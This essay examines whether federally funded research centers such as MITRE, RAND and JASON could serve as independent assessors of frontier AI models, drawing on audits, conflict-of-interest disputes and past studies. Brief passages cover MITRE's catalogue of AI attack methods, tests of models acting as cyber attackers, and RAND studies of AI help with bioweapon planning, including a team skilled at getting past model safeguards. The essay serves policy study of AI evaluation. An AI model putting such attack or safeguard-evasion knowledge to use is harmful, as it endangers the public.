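A publicly funded center can still have close ties to industry through its trustees, who usually hold other positions. In 1995, *Defense Research and Development*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), listed the positions held by the 141 people who had overseen the Pentagon's FFRDCs in fiscal 1993. Sixteen of them sat on more than one of the centers' boards, and 21 were retired generals or admirals. MITRE's 21 trustees had 154 current affiliations, including nine with leading defence contractors and 73 with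 other companies.

Thirteen of the trustees also belonged to the Defense Science Board, making up 21% of its members. This panel of outsiders advises the Pentagon and would soon review the FFRDCs.

People also moved from the boards into government. In 1993, eight trustees, officers and advisers left for senior federal posts, four of them from MITRE. William Perry and John Deutch, who had advised MITRE's board, became secretary and deputy secretary of defense. Anita Jones, a trustee, became director of defense research and engineering, the official who set policy and funding levels for all the Pentagon's FFRDCs.

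The list shows that the centers, their sponsors and the sponsors' advisers had some people in common, and AI testing draws on an even smaller pool of people. GAO did not accuse anyone on the list of bias, and an agency that excluded advisers for having held other jobs would find few competent ones. Congress also cut spending on the centers, which fell by almost 26% between 1990 and 1995, so their powerful connections did not protect their budgets.

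A year later GAO examined the safeguards and, in the summary of *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), called the Pentagon's controls on objectivity "sparse and inadequate". The Pentagon generally agreed with the report. It had no common standard and let each sponsor write its own. The Navy's center, run by the CNA Corporation, required a yearly conflict-of-interest statement from every employee and could dismiss people who hid a conflict. In its agreement with the Pentagon, MITRE promised only to avoid putting its staff in positions where they would have a conflict.

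Disclosure did not help much either. All the trustees had declared their affiliations, but the Pentagon's inspector general found that contracting officers for nine of ten FFRDCs did not personally know about them.

Auditors also reviewed MITRE's use of its fee, the money it received on top of its costs, and judged only 11% of the spending they reviewed for 1993 to be ordinary and necessary for running the center. Other spending went on lavish entertainment, officers' personal expenses and generous staff benefits. These findings show that nonprofit status alone does not keep an organisation frugal, though they are not evidence that MITRE slanted its advice.

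### Two reviews and a rebuttal

Commercial firms complained throughout these years that the Pentagon gave FFRDCs work that the firms could do. The inspector general largely agreed. He reviewed 229 projects and found that sponsors had failed to justify giving 223 of them to an FFRDC without competition. About 30% of the officials who ordered the work said that ease and speed had influenced their choice. The Pentagon replied that his standards were unreasonable, and that getting a quick response from people who already know the problem is one of the main reasons to have such centers.

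Congress ordered a review from the Defense Science Board, which published *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers* in 1995. Its task force found the centers' work of high quality and wanted to keep all of them. It attributed the "trust problem" to the Pentagon, which decided privately what work the centers would do, and recommended a standing panel of outsiders to check those decisions. MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation, which advises on military space systems, were the hardest cases because companies could do much of their work.

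Sponsors told the task force that an outside center is better protected than a government office from command pressure and official doctrine. That is plausible, since a general cannot order a MITRE engineer to change a conclusion. But the task force also noted that more than 90% of the Pentagon's FFRDC funding came through individual projects or programs. Although the centers were promised a long-term existence, they had to keep winning most of their budget from the officials they advised, which gave them the same reason to please those officials that a contractor has to please its customer.

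The Pentagon set up the outside panel, again under the Defense Science Board, and its first report was much harsher. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* (1997), the members unanimously agreed that firms could do much of the centers' work and that the Pentagon should open that work to competition. They also feared the centers were losing touch with commercial technology. At MITRE and Aerospace, they heard about display and data-handling systems that seemed less advanced than those they knew from industry.

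The panel had its own leanings. Its six members included the head of a technology trade association and executives from Texas Instruments and Loral, which both had defence businesses. More competition would have suited companies like these.

The under secretary responsible for acquisition rejected the report in April 1997. He wrote that the panel had gone beyond its task and wrongly assumed that FFRDCs exist only for work that nobody else can do. The Air Force's leaders had recommended ignoring the findings and disbanding the panel. The director of defense research and engineering coordinated the Pentagon's response. Jones had taken that post in 1993.

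The Pentagon had the better argument about the rule itself, because the regulation's test is who can do the work more effectively. But the Pentagon's evidence was weaker. It relied heavily on the satisfaction of the officials who used the centers, and they may have been satisfied because the centers told them what they wanted to hear.

According to the reply, the Air Force had considered a proposed merger between Aerospace and SAIC, a commercial contractor. Other firms that routinely shared trade secrets with Aerospace opposed the merger because they feared conflicts of interest. They evidently valued the center's promise not to compete with them. AI developers would probably also share more with a center that sells nothing than with Scale AI, which Meta partly owns.

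The panel's worry about outdated technology is also more serious for AI than it was for display screens. In the 1990s an engineer could buy the best commercial equipment and study it, but the most capable AI models may exist only inside the companies that train them. A center could fall behind because those companies don't give it access.

### What has changed since

These audits are about thirty years old, and the Pentagon has since tightened its oversight. It must now approve all work for its FFRDCs before contracting for it, and in 2019 it issued a department-wide instruction on managing the centers. Advance approval reduces the risk that officials give a center work out of convenience, but it also gives them another chance to block questions they don't want studied.

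In 2021 the Congressional Research Service still listed weak oversight, competition with firms, "mission creep" and contracts awarded without competition among Congress's concerns. Its May 2026 edition of *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* says that the long relationship between center and sponsor "is presumed to convey" benefits such as better recruitment. "Presumed" is fair, because the reviews of the 1990s mostly measured satisfaction and compliance, and none tested whether FFRDC findings were more accurate than those of contractors or civil servants.

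### MITRE's many jobs

MITRE began in 1958 with the single task of turning a design for a computerized air defense system into a working network for the Air Force. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory had designed the system, which linked radars so that officers could direct fighters against Soviet bombers. In 1995 MITRE's defense center was the largest of the Pentagon's eleven, with $374 million in funding and about 2,100 technical staff.

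MITRE now runs six FFRDCs. They serve the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Department of Homeland Security, health agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a group of agencies that includes the Internal Revenue Service. For years, MITRE also held the contract through which agencies ordered JASON's studies. Having several sponsors makes MITRE as a whole less dependent on any one of them, but each center still has a single main customer or a small group of customers.

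MITRE's work ranges from advice on what to buy to engineering air traffic systems. It also runs services that people outside government use every day. The best known is the CVE catalogue, which MITRE started in 1999. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone who has to fix the flaw knows they are referring to the same one.

In April 2025 the catalogue nearly lost its funding. On April 15, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the catalogue's board that the government's contract for running it would expire the next day. Security specialists around the world protested. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which paid for the work, then used an option to extend the contract by eleven months. Members of the board announced a new foundation to take over the catalogue, citing its dependence on a single government sponsor.

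MITRE had run the catalogue of software vulnerabilities for 25 years and its staff were ready to continue, but the money came through an order with its own end date. The long-term agreement behind the center did not guarantee renewal of that order. An archive of AI test results would face the same risk if a government funded it this way. Other countries would also have reason to build their own archives, as the European Union did when it opened a vulnerability database in May 2025.

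MITRE lost people that spring too. It told the state of Virginia that it would lay off 442 employees at its McLean headquarters, out of a total staff of roughly 10,000. The Trump administration's cost-cutting office had listed more than $28 million in cancelled MITRE contracts, a small share of MITRE's annual revenue of more than $2 billion. But MITRE's centers may not compete for commercial work. This restriction protects MITRE's objectivity, and it also makes the workforce more vulnerable to a sponsor's cuts because MITRE cannot easily find other projects for idle staff.

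### When a vendor pays MITRE

MITRE has also worked for companies whose products it judged. In the 1990s the Pentagon rejected its plan for an affiliate to do commercial and other non-FFRDC work. MITRE's board responded in 1996 with a separation much stricter than a firewall between two teams. It split off a corporation with its own trustees and officers, and the two corporations could not subcontract work to each other.

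Under a looser arrangement in 2022, Dominion Voting Systems hired MITRE to review a study by Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who had found ways to change votes on the Dominion machines used in Georgia. MITRE judged the attacks impractical in a real election. When a court released both documents in 2023, more than two dozen security experts asked MITRE to retract its review. They objected that it assumed access to the machines was strictly controlled, even though outsiders had already copied election software in one Georgia county.

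The experts' criticism does not prove that Dominion's money influenced MITRE, which may have accepted a bad assumption for other reasons. But the assumption favoured Dominion, which paid for the review, and readers may have trusted the review more because of MITRE's reputation as a government adviser. An AI developer could pay for a similarly reassuring review.

A related problem is that vendors can opt out of MITRE's tests of security software. Vendors have paid a MITRE foundation to test their products against simulated attacks, and MITRE publishes the results. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they preferred to spend their engineers' time elsewhere. That may be true, but a public test loses much of its value when leading vendors can stay away, as UK AISI found when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

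### MITRE's own AI tests

MITRE has experience with AI security. It maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, and in 2024 it opened a laboratory for testing AI. In December 2025 NIST committed $20 million to two AI centers at MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

MITRE's most relevant study, *OCCULT* (Kouremetis et al., 2025), tested how well language models could support cyberattacks. It used multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods and had models act as attackers on a simulated network. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Newer models from Meta and Mistral did better in the simulation than older ones.

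This was competent work on a question that governments care about. The simulated network was a better test than the multiple-choice questions, which measure knowledge, because a model that knows an attack may still fail to carry it out. The study shows that MITRE can build cyber tests. But anyone could download the models it tested, so the study is little evidence of whether Anthropic or OpenAI would give MITRE an unreleased model, or of how quickly MITRE's staff could assess one.

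### A new laboratory at Commerce

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, has published two proposals for using FFRDCs in AI. The more ambitious one, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, was written after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new center to study how AI models behave, develop tests, look for security risks and advise on export controls. The department's existing testing body, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), would supervise the center.

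A small version of the laboratory would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation of American Scientists models the full version on the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million. That is about $186,000 a person, including offices and computers, which is well under half the median pay of software engineers at AI companies. The federation expects some researchers to accept lower pay in exchange for interesting problems and the freedom to publish. Some surely would, but a laboratory on that budget could not match company pay for many researchers.

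The alternative is to hire more civil servants. The Air Force tried this in the 1990s, expecting to save money by replacing contractors, and received 3,300 applications for 167 posts at one location. Government jobs can therefore attract many applicants. But the pay gap for AI researchers is much wider, so an FFRDC's freedom over salaries probably matters more today.

Setting up the laboratory would take about 18 months from the first announcement, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate based partly on two centers that MITRE runs. NIST announced its cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract in September 2014. The length of cyber task that a model can finish would grow between five and fourteen times in 18 months, at the two rates of progress that UK AISI has estimated, so the laboratory would have to redesign its first tests before it opened. This is a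 good reason to start small, with people who already run tests at CAISI.

Supervision would also be weak. CAISI would have to judge a laboratory with perhaps thirteen times its own budget, and both would recruit from the same few experts. A sponsor can legally found an FFRDC only if it has expertise of its own, so Congress would need to enlarge CAISI at the same time.

A more basic difficulty is that the laboratory's purposes could conflict. The federation wants it to find security risks and also to help sell American AI abroad, but a finding that a leading American model is dangerous would hurt those sales. The laboratory's only sponsor would be the Commerce Department, which promotes exports and in June 2026 ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. If the laboratory had existed then, it would have had to tell Commerce whether the order was justified. A five-year agreement would have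 made an honest answer easier to give, but MITRE's experience in 2025 suggests that Commerce could still have cut the laboratory's projects.

### Existing centers as outside assessors

The second proposal avoids most of the delay by using centers that already have secure buildings, cleared staff and Pentagon contracts. Mingyan Liu makes it in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo on Executive Order 14409, the June order that set up voluntary government vetting of AI models. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps write the secret tests and decides which models meet the threshold.

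Under the plan, agencies would still write the tests. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would order an assessment from one of four centers: MITRE's defence center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, or a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). The developer would give the center access to the model directly. The center's staff would run the tests in an isolated environment, keep the logs and code, and report whether the model was above or below each threshold, or that they could not determine which. The NSA director would then decide.

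The middle category is a good idea because reassuring results are hard to check. Complete logs would also let a second team check the first team's work. Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, with a one-year pilot if money is short. These are rough figures, but even the lowest is twice CAISI's annual budget.

Liu argues that the centers have no stake in the result because their agreements restrict outside work and developers do not fund them. Liu is broadly right about the centers but overlooks the organizations that run them. An AI company could hire another part of MITRE, as Dominion did, while MITRE's defence center was testing the company's model. The Pentagon could forbid this in its order, and MITRE's 1996 corporate split shows that MITRE can accept strict separation when its sponsor insists.

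The centers' independence from the NSA is more doubtful. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four. The NSA was also the direct sponsor of the IDA center when the Defense Science Board listed the Pentagon's FFRDCs in 1997. Liu considers these close relationships an advantage because the staff know the agencies' needs and already handle their secrets. But a center that depends on NSA funding would be checking a model against the NSA's tests, for a decision by the NSA's director. It could usefully catch technical mistakes, but it might hesitate to report that the tests were badly designed.

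Congress once dealt with a similar problem. By 1995 it had required that one kind of FFRDC work go to an organisation with no financial ties to the armed services, and to people whose earlier careers posed no conflict of interest. It could require the same independence from the NSA here. That would probably rule out the IDA center. The other three would need a budget that the NSA could not cut.

Thirty days is also a short time to arrange and finish an assessment. If the Pentagon approved each order separately, paperwork could take up much of that time before testing began. A standing order, agreed in advance with one or two centers, would avoid this delay. The centers could also practise on public models, so that their staff knew the tools before a developer handed over a new model.

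## What does RAND's record show about paymasters and unwelcome findings?

RAND, a nonprofit that runs four FFRDCs, has advised the American government since the late 1940s. Its analysts have several times told powerful customers things they did not want to hear, and some of those customers retaliated. The outcomes of these disputes are better evidence of independence than the user satisfaction that the Pentagon cited in the 1990s, although there are few cases and the political circumstances differed in each.

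### Leaving Douglas Aircraft

RAND began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft, which made military planes. General Hap Arnold, who had led the Army's air forces during the war, wanted scientists to keep working on military problems. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*, he gave the project's 200 researchers wide latitude in choosing subjects. But they could see the Air Force's plans and advise it on what to buy, while Douglas hoped to sell it aircraft. Rival manufacturers distrusted the project, and Douglas came to fear that officers were sending orders elsewhere to avoid appearing to favour the company.

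A procurement lawyer today would find all three kinds of organizational conflict of interest in this arrangement. To remedy it, RAND separated from Douglas, becoming an independent nonprofit corporation in May 1948 and taking over the contract that November, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in operating funds.

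The split removed the manufacturer's interest in the findings, but RAND's dominant customer was still the Air Force, which had strong views about bombers. The Ford Foundation enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify its research, but the Air Force remained the main customer for years.

### Bombers within reach of a Soviet attack

In the early 1950s the Air Force planned to move many of its bombers to overseas bases near the Soviet Union in a crisis and attack from there. RAND began studying these bases in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from the Air Staff, the service's headquarters. The original assignment was mainly about how to choose and supply them. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, thought it more important to ask whether bombers on those bases would survive a surprise attack.

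In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) measured how far each possible base was from its targets, good entry points into Soviet defences, its supplies and the places from which an enemy could attack it. They then estimated how those distances affected costs and losses, including bombers destroyed on the ground. A base close to the Soviet Union shortened the trip for American bombers, but also for Soviet bombers attacking the base. The analysts recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly to refuel them.

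Officers in Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, did not welcome civilians rewriting their war plan. But the analysts had the support of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, who had asked RAND in 1952 to speed up the work. The team briefed the Air Staff and several commands, and the Air Force accepted the main recommendations in late 1953. Historians disagree about how much credit RAND deserves, because the command was already moving towards flying from American bases.

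The finding survived, so a sponsor can evidently accept criticism of its plans. But the recommendation protected the Air Force's bombers, and a finding that the country needed fewer of them would have met more resistance.

It helped that the broad contract let Wohlstetter change the question and that RAND had wide access to information about the Air Force's operations, technology, intelligence and plans. An AI assessor with a fixed list of tests would find it much harder to tell a ministry that it had asked about the wrong danger. The study was also secret, so the Air Force could hear the criticism in private. It carried a notice that its conclusions were not official policy, as did Gladstone's report on AI seventy years later.

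### A book about surrender

In August 1958 the pressure came from Congress, after the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reported that the Defense Department was paying for studies of how the United States might surrender in a war. The Senate spent a full day debating the matter, which Time called "the year's silliest issue". Much of the anger was about *Strategic Surrender*, a new RAND book by Paul Kecskemeti. The book, a history of surrenders in the Second World War, questioned the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender.

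Senator Richard Russell proposed a ban on spending federal money to study an American surrender. American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead than Red Amendment* (2004) explains that the proposal also threatened the salary of any official who tolerated such a study. The Senate passed it overwhelmingly, and it became law.

American Diplomacy describes the amendment as a cure for a problem that did not really exist, but the facts may be a little more complicated. *More About Strategic Surrender*, a 1958 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that people had confused RAND's book with a separate study of survival and surrender, and quoted a senator who named the Pentagon official behind that study.

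Kecskemeti's book stayed in print and its argument survived, but Congress had banned its subject. Such a ban is worse for an assessor than an attack on one report because it prevents later studies. A government study of what to do after losing control of an AI system could be received the same way, especially if it had a similarly unfortunate title.

### Working for McNamara

Robert McNamara became defense secretary in 1961 and hired several people from RAND to help him control the armed services' budgets. Charles Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller. Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen, an author of the bases study, also took important posts. They compared weapons by what each would add for its cost, a method RAND had done much to develop. The B-70, a bomber the Air Force badly wanted, did poorly in such comparisons, and McNamara refused to put it into production.

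RAND also took contracts from McNamara's office. Air Force leaders felt they were paying for an organisation that helped their opponents. They pressed RAND to put Air Force work first and wanted a say in what it did for the rest of the Pentagon. Their funding gave them strong leverage. Franklin Collbohm, RAND's president, had come from Douglas Aircraft with the original project and largely sympathised with the Air Force, but many of his analysts did not.

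RAND kept working for McNamara's office, and the B-70 never entered service. This was a harder test than the bases study because the analysis led RAND's oldest customer, the Air Force, to lose something it valued. RAND withstood the test mainly because a second customer, who outranked the Air Force, wanted the analysis. An assessor that worked only for the Air Force would have had much less freedom to produce it.

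RAND was also now close to McNamara's office, where former RAND staff held senior jobs. When Collbohm retired, the trustees chose Rowen to succeed him.

### Vietnam and the Pentagon Papers

During the Vietnam War, RAND's analysts disagreed, and the sponsors could choose whom to believe. In 1964 the Pentagon asked RAND to find out what motivated the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell interviewed prisoners and defectors and described a disciplined, committed enemy that was unlikely to give up. Senior officials heard their briefing, but the United States still escalated the war.

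Leon Gouré then took over the project and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He reported that air attacks were hurting the guerrillas' morale and that more attacks would help. The Air Force and McNamara's office liked his findings, and the project grew. Other RAND analysts read the same interviews and objected. One of them, Konrad Kellen, concluded that the United States could not coerce the enemy into giving up. RAND eventually replaced Gouré, but by then his reports had circulated in Washington for about two years.

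Gouré seems to have believed what he wrote, and no one needed to order him to please the Air Force. Officials paid for more of the work whose answers they preferred. This is a clearer case of capture than anything in the audits of the 1990s. But RAND kept the transcripts of about 2,400 interviews, so colleagues could check Gouré's reading.

In October 1969 Kellen and five colleagues, including Daniel Ellsberg, published a letter urging the United States to withdraw from Vietnam within a year. Rowen allowed it, even though the Pentagon provided most of RAND's funding. Ellsberg had meanwhile begun secretly copying a classified history of the war, which McNamara had ordered in 1967 and RAND kept in its safes. The history, now known as the Pentagon Papers, showed that several administrations had misled the public. *The New York Times* began publishing it in June 1971, and the Supreme Court refused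 to block publication.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird ordered the Air Force to take charge of classified documents at RAND, and Rowen left the presidency within months. RAND kept its main contracts. The episode is poor evidence of RAND's candour, because the Pentagon owned the history and an individual leaked it against the rules. But it shows how quickly a sponsor can take back control of secrets, much as a developer can withdraw access to a model.

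### More funders, and different ones

RAND reduced its dependence on the Air Force by finding more clients. It expanded its work on cities, health and other domestic subjects in the late 1960s and has added clients ever since. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, lists more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The largest entry, for the defense secretary's office and other national security agencies, was $82.1 million, about 17%. The Air Force supplied $55.7 million, or 12%, so RAND could now survive if a general cut off its funding.

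But federal agencies together supplied about 71% of RAND's funding, and they all answer to one president. Spreading work among them therefore protects RAND much better if it angers one agency than if it angers the White House. Companies supplied only $2.9 million, although RAND's private clients include Microsoft in the Netherlands, whose parent develops AI.

Gifts have been RAND's fastest-growing source of revenue. They brought in $9.9 million a year when *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners* appeared in 2020. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show contributions of $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 and $96.7 million in fiscal 2025, while revenue from contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million. Accounting may exaggerate the jump, because RAND counts unconditional pledges when it receives them, even if the money comes later. Donors attached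 restrictions to about three-quarters of fiscal 2025 contributions.

RAND uses this money partly for projects too new or too urgent to attract ordinary clients. That could be valuable in AI if it let RAND study a danger that no agency wanted to pay to investigate. But it also gives donors some influence over which dangers RAND studies, and one donor has been especially important to its work on AI.

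### The dispute over Biden's AI order

That donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023 for a policy training programme and a research fund. Another $10.5 million followed in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had discretion over both gifts. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists a further $10 million in September 2025.

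On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to test their most advanced AI models and report the results to the government. *Politico* reported that December that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the section with those requirements. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the order would protect established AI companies and that RAND had personal and financial ties to them. He also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress about six weeks before Biden signed it.

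A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, and that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with *Politico*'s account, since RAND staff can write drafts without Matheny's involvement. RAND also routinely advises officials on request.

Cruz described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Matheny had already left in December 2023, but he was a trustee when Biden signed the order, and Anthropic was one of the companies it would affect.

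The donor, Moskovitz, was also a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit from it personally, but the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

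RAND clearly influenced the order, but the evidence does not show that donors dictated its advice. Open Philanthropy said that Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed it, so a simpler explanation for their agreement is that it backed someone whose views it already liked and had no need to give instructions. Cruz was still right to ask, because a government cannot easily tell from the outside whether a donor influenced the advice or just agreed with it.

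RAND helped draft the order, so a later bid to test models under it could also have raised the problem of biased ground rules, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

RAND now names the grantmakers and donors who gave at least $100,000 in the year. The 2025 list includes a fund that gave on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, and Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic. The list does not include the size of each gift or match donors to projects. An agency that wanted RAND to assess an Anthropic model would have to ask who had paid for the team.

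### A reassuring study of biological attacks

RAND's AI assessments are a more direct test of its candour. In the summer of 2023, it examined whether chatbots could help terrorists plan a biological attack. An interim report that October led to alarming headlines. The final results, published in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), were much more reassuring.

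The study used teams of three, most of which combined a strategist with people who knew some biology and some AI. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four imaginary groups, such as a doomsday cult. For each group, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and a language model, with a different model for each team. The researchers assigned the 12 main teams at random. Four biology experts and four security experts scored every plan from 1 to 9 and discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so a good score on one could not fully make up for a bad score on the other.

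Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and those with a language model averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to count as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the abilities of the models they tested.

The study could have missed a moderate benefit, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Differences between teams probably mattered more than access to a model, as three extra teams showed. Two with little knowledge of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model, while one made up of people skilled at getting past safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of any team. However, fewer experts had scored that team's plan, and the team succeeded mainly by reading scientific papers.

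One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the study measured that model together with its safeguards and cannot show what it would have done without them.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They listed design weaknesses that could have hidden a real effect, and said they had not measured how far the models were from being dangerous. RAND was less careful when it announced the result. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) quoted RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack, and objected that the study had examined only planning. Carrying out an attack also takes laboratory work, which nobody in the exercise did.

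The report also contains a small arithmetic error. It says 0.0001% of terrorist attacks over fifty years used a biological weapon, but its own numbers, 36 out of 209,706, make it about 0.02%. The error does not affect the result, but several named reviewers missed it.

To its credit, RAND published a finding that undercut its own earlier headlines and that donors worried about AI were unlikely to welcome. But the AI companies that had supplied access to the models had good reason to like the result, so it was unwelcome to only some of the interested parties. RAND screens its projects for conflicts of interest and has a policy of disclosing who funds its published research. Even so, readers cannot tell exactly who the interested parties were, because RAND attributed the funding only to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and did not name the models or the companies.

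### Why later studies were more worried

Nearly two years later, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which had a very different message. Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three models from 2024, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that all three gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that AI models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

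The 2024 models were a generation or more newer than those in the earlier study, but the method had changed at least as much. Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group and judged the answers themselves, so they could not use their conversations with the models to measure uplift over a search engine, which the earlier study had tried to measure.

The two teams also set different standards for danger. Mouton and colleagues discounted troubling answers that matched what anyone could find online, while Brent and McKelvey considered accurate guidance worrying in itself. Many specialists believe that biological weapons require tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skill that is hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey think this belief has made safety assessments too reassuring. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case is a useful warning,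 but making an explosive differs from growing a virus, and we can infer little from one success about how many others tried and failed.

This difference in judgement came partly from a change of authors. McKelvey had already co-written *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) and had no part in writing the reassuring study. RAND also published the two papers in different series. The reassuring study was a research report, a series for findings and analysis, while the later paper appeared among RAND's "expert insights", which offer perspectives on timely issues. An official who knows only that both came from RAND could easily give them equal weight.

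*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the models themselves improved. It compares successive generations of models on biology tests, whereas the contrast between the 2024 and 2025 papers depends on comparing two studies with different methods. Many of the tasks no longer distinguish one model from another, and recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks. Researchers believe these hard tasks are relevant to real risks, but the written tests don't establish this because they leave out laboratory work. Repeating the 2023 exercise with current models and more teams would show more directly how much the danger has grown.

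Some of RAND's recent work starts by assuming the danger. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic from an AI-generated virus. Such exercises can expose gaps in a government's plans, but they don't show how likely such a virus is. In August 2026 another RAND report proposed nine ways to reduce the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report considers that risk potentially catastrophic yet manageable. This is a calmer view than that of Brent and McKelvey, who doubted that better tests alone would avert catastrophe. The difference suggests that RAND does not impose a single view on its analysts.

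## What does JASON's record show about part-time outside scientists?

JASON is a group of scientists that has advised American defence and intelligence agencies since 1960. Most of its members are professors with permanent university jobs, so they keep their careers even if an angry sponsor ends their summer work. This is a simpler protection than RAND's, which comes from having many clients.

### Six weeks in La Jolla

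About 20 physicists, mostly theorists, formed JASON after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. By 2011 it had 30 to 40 members, all with top-secret clearances, according to Finkbeiner's *JASON past, present, and future* (2011). They meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to answer questions from five to ten government agencies. JASON works out each question with the agency and wants it specific enough to answer with equations and scientific principles. It turns down social science questions and says it does not give policy advice.

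MITRE holds JASON's contract and manages its work. Under the arrangement that lasted until 2019, the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with MITRE, and any agency could order a JASON study by adding a task order to it. This saved the other agencies most of the trouble of arranging their own contracts. An official explained the arrangement to Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who reported it in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019).

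JASON's leaders choose new members, who can stay as long as they like unless the leaders ask them to go. An official who wants a friendlier answer therefore cannot appoint people likely to give it. The Pentagon picks its other scientific advisers itself, often from defence companies. JASON's members also have little financial reason to please anyone. In 2004 they were paid $850 a day, or about $25,500 for six five-day weeks, and could have earned ten times as much advising industry.

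Agencies seem to value this bluntness at least some of the time. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that handing JASON an unworkable technology was like throwing raw meat to a lion. The Pentagon dropped an army project for a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electric current, after JASON found that fitting one on a tank would take too many miracles. But JASON doesn't track what happens to its studies, and most of them go into classified programmes, so nobody can say how typical the rail gun case is.

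Because JASON chooses its own members, its blind spots can also persist. Its founders had worked on the Manhattan Project or trained under people who had, and they felt a need to control nuclear weapons. Half a century later, its leaders still spoke of a duty to that heritage. This outlook did not come from sponsors, and they cannot easily correct it if it leads the group to wrong conclusions.

Part-time work also has practical drawbacks. Members have laboratories and families, so some come only four days a week or skip a summer. Their absences disrupt the long arguments that make the studies good. JASON occasionally does experiments, but it mostly judges evidence supplied by sponsors and their laboratories. Its members can reject a weak argument without fear, but they have much less power to collect missing data. Members do tend to stay for many years, which helps preserve expertise. The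 incoming head in 2011 had been a member for 14 years, which was less than the median.

### Two studies of the Vietnam War

In 1966 JASON scientists took part in a summer study of the Vietnam War for Robert McNamara. They found that bombing North Vietnam had not measurably reduced its ability to support the fighting in the South. At about the same time, RAND's Leon Gouré was telling the Air Force that air attacks were working. McNamara therefore had two conflicting outside assessments, and the one from the part-time scientists was better.

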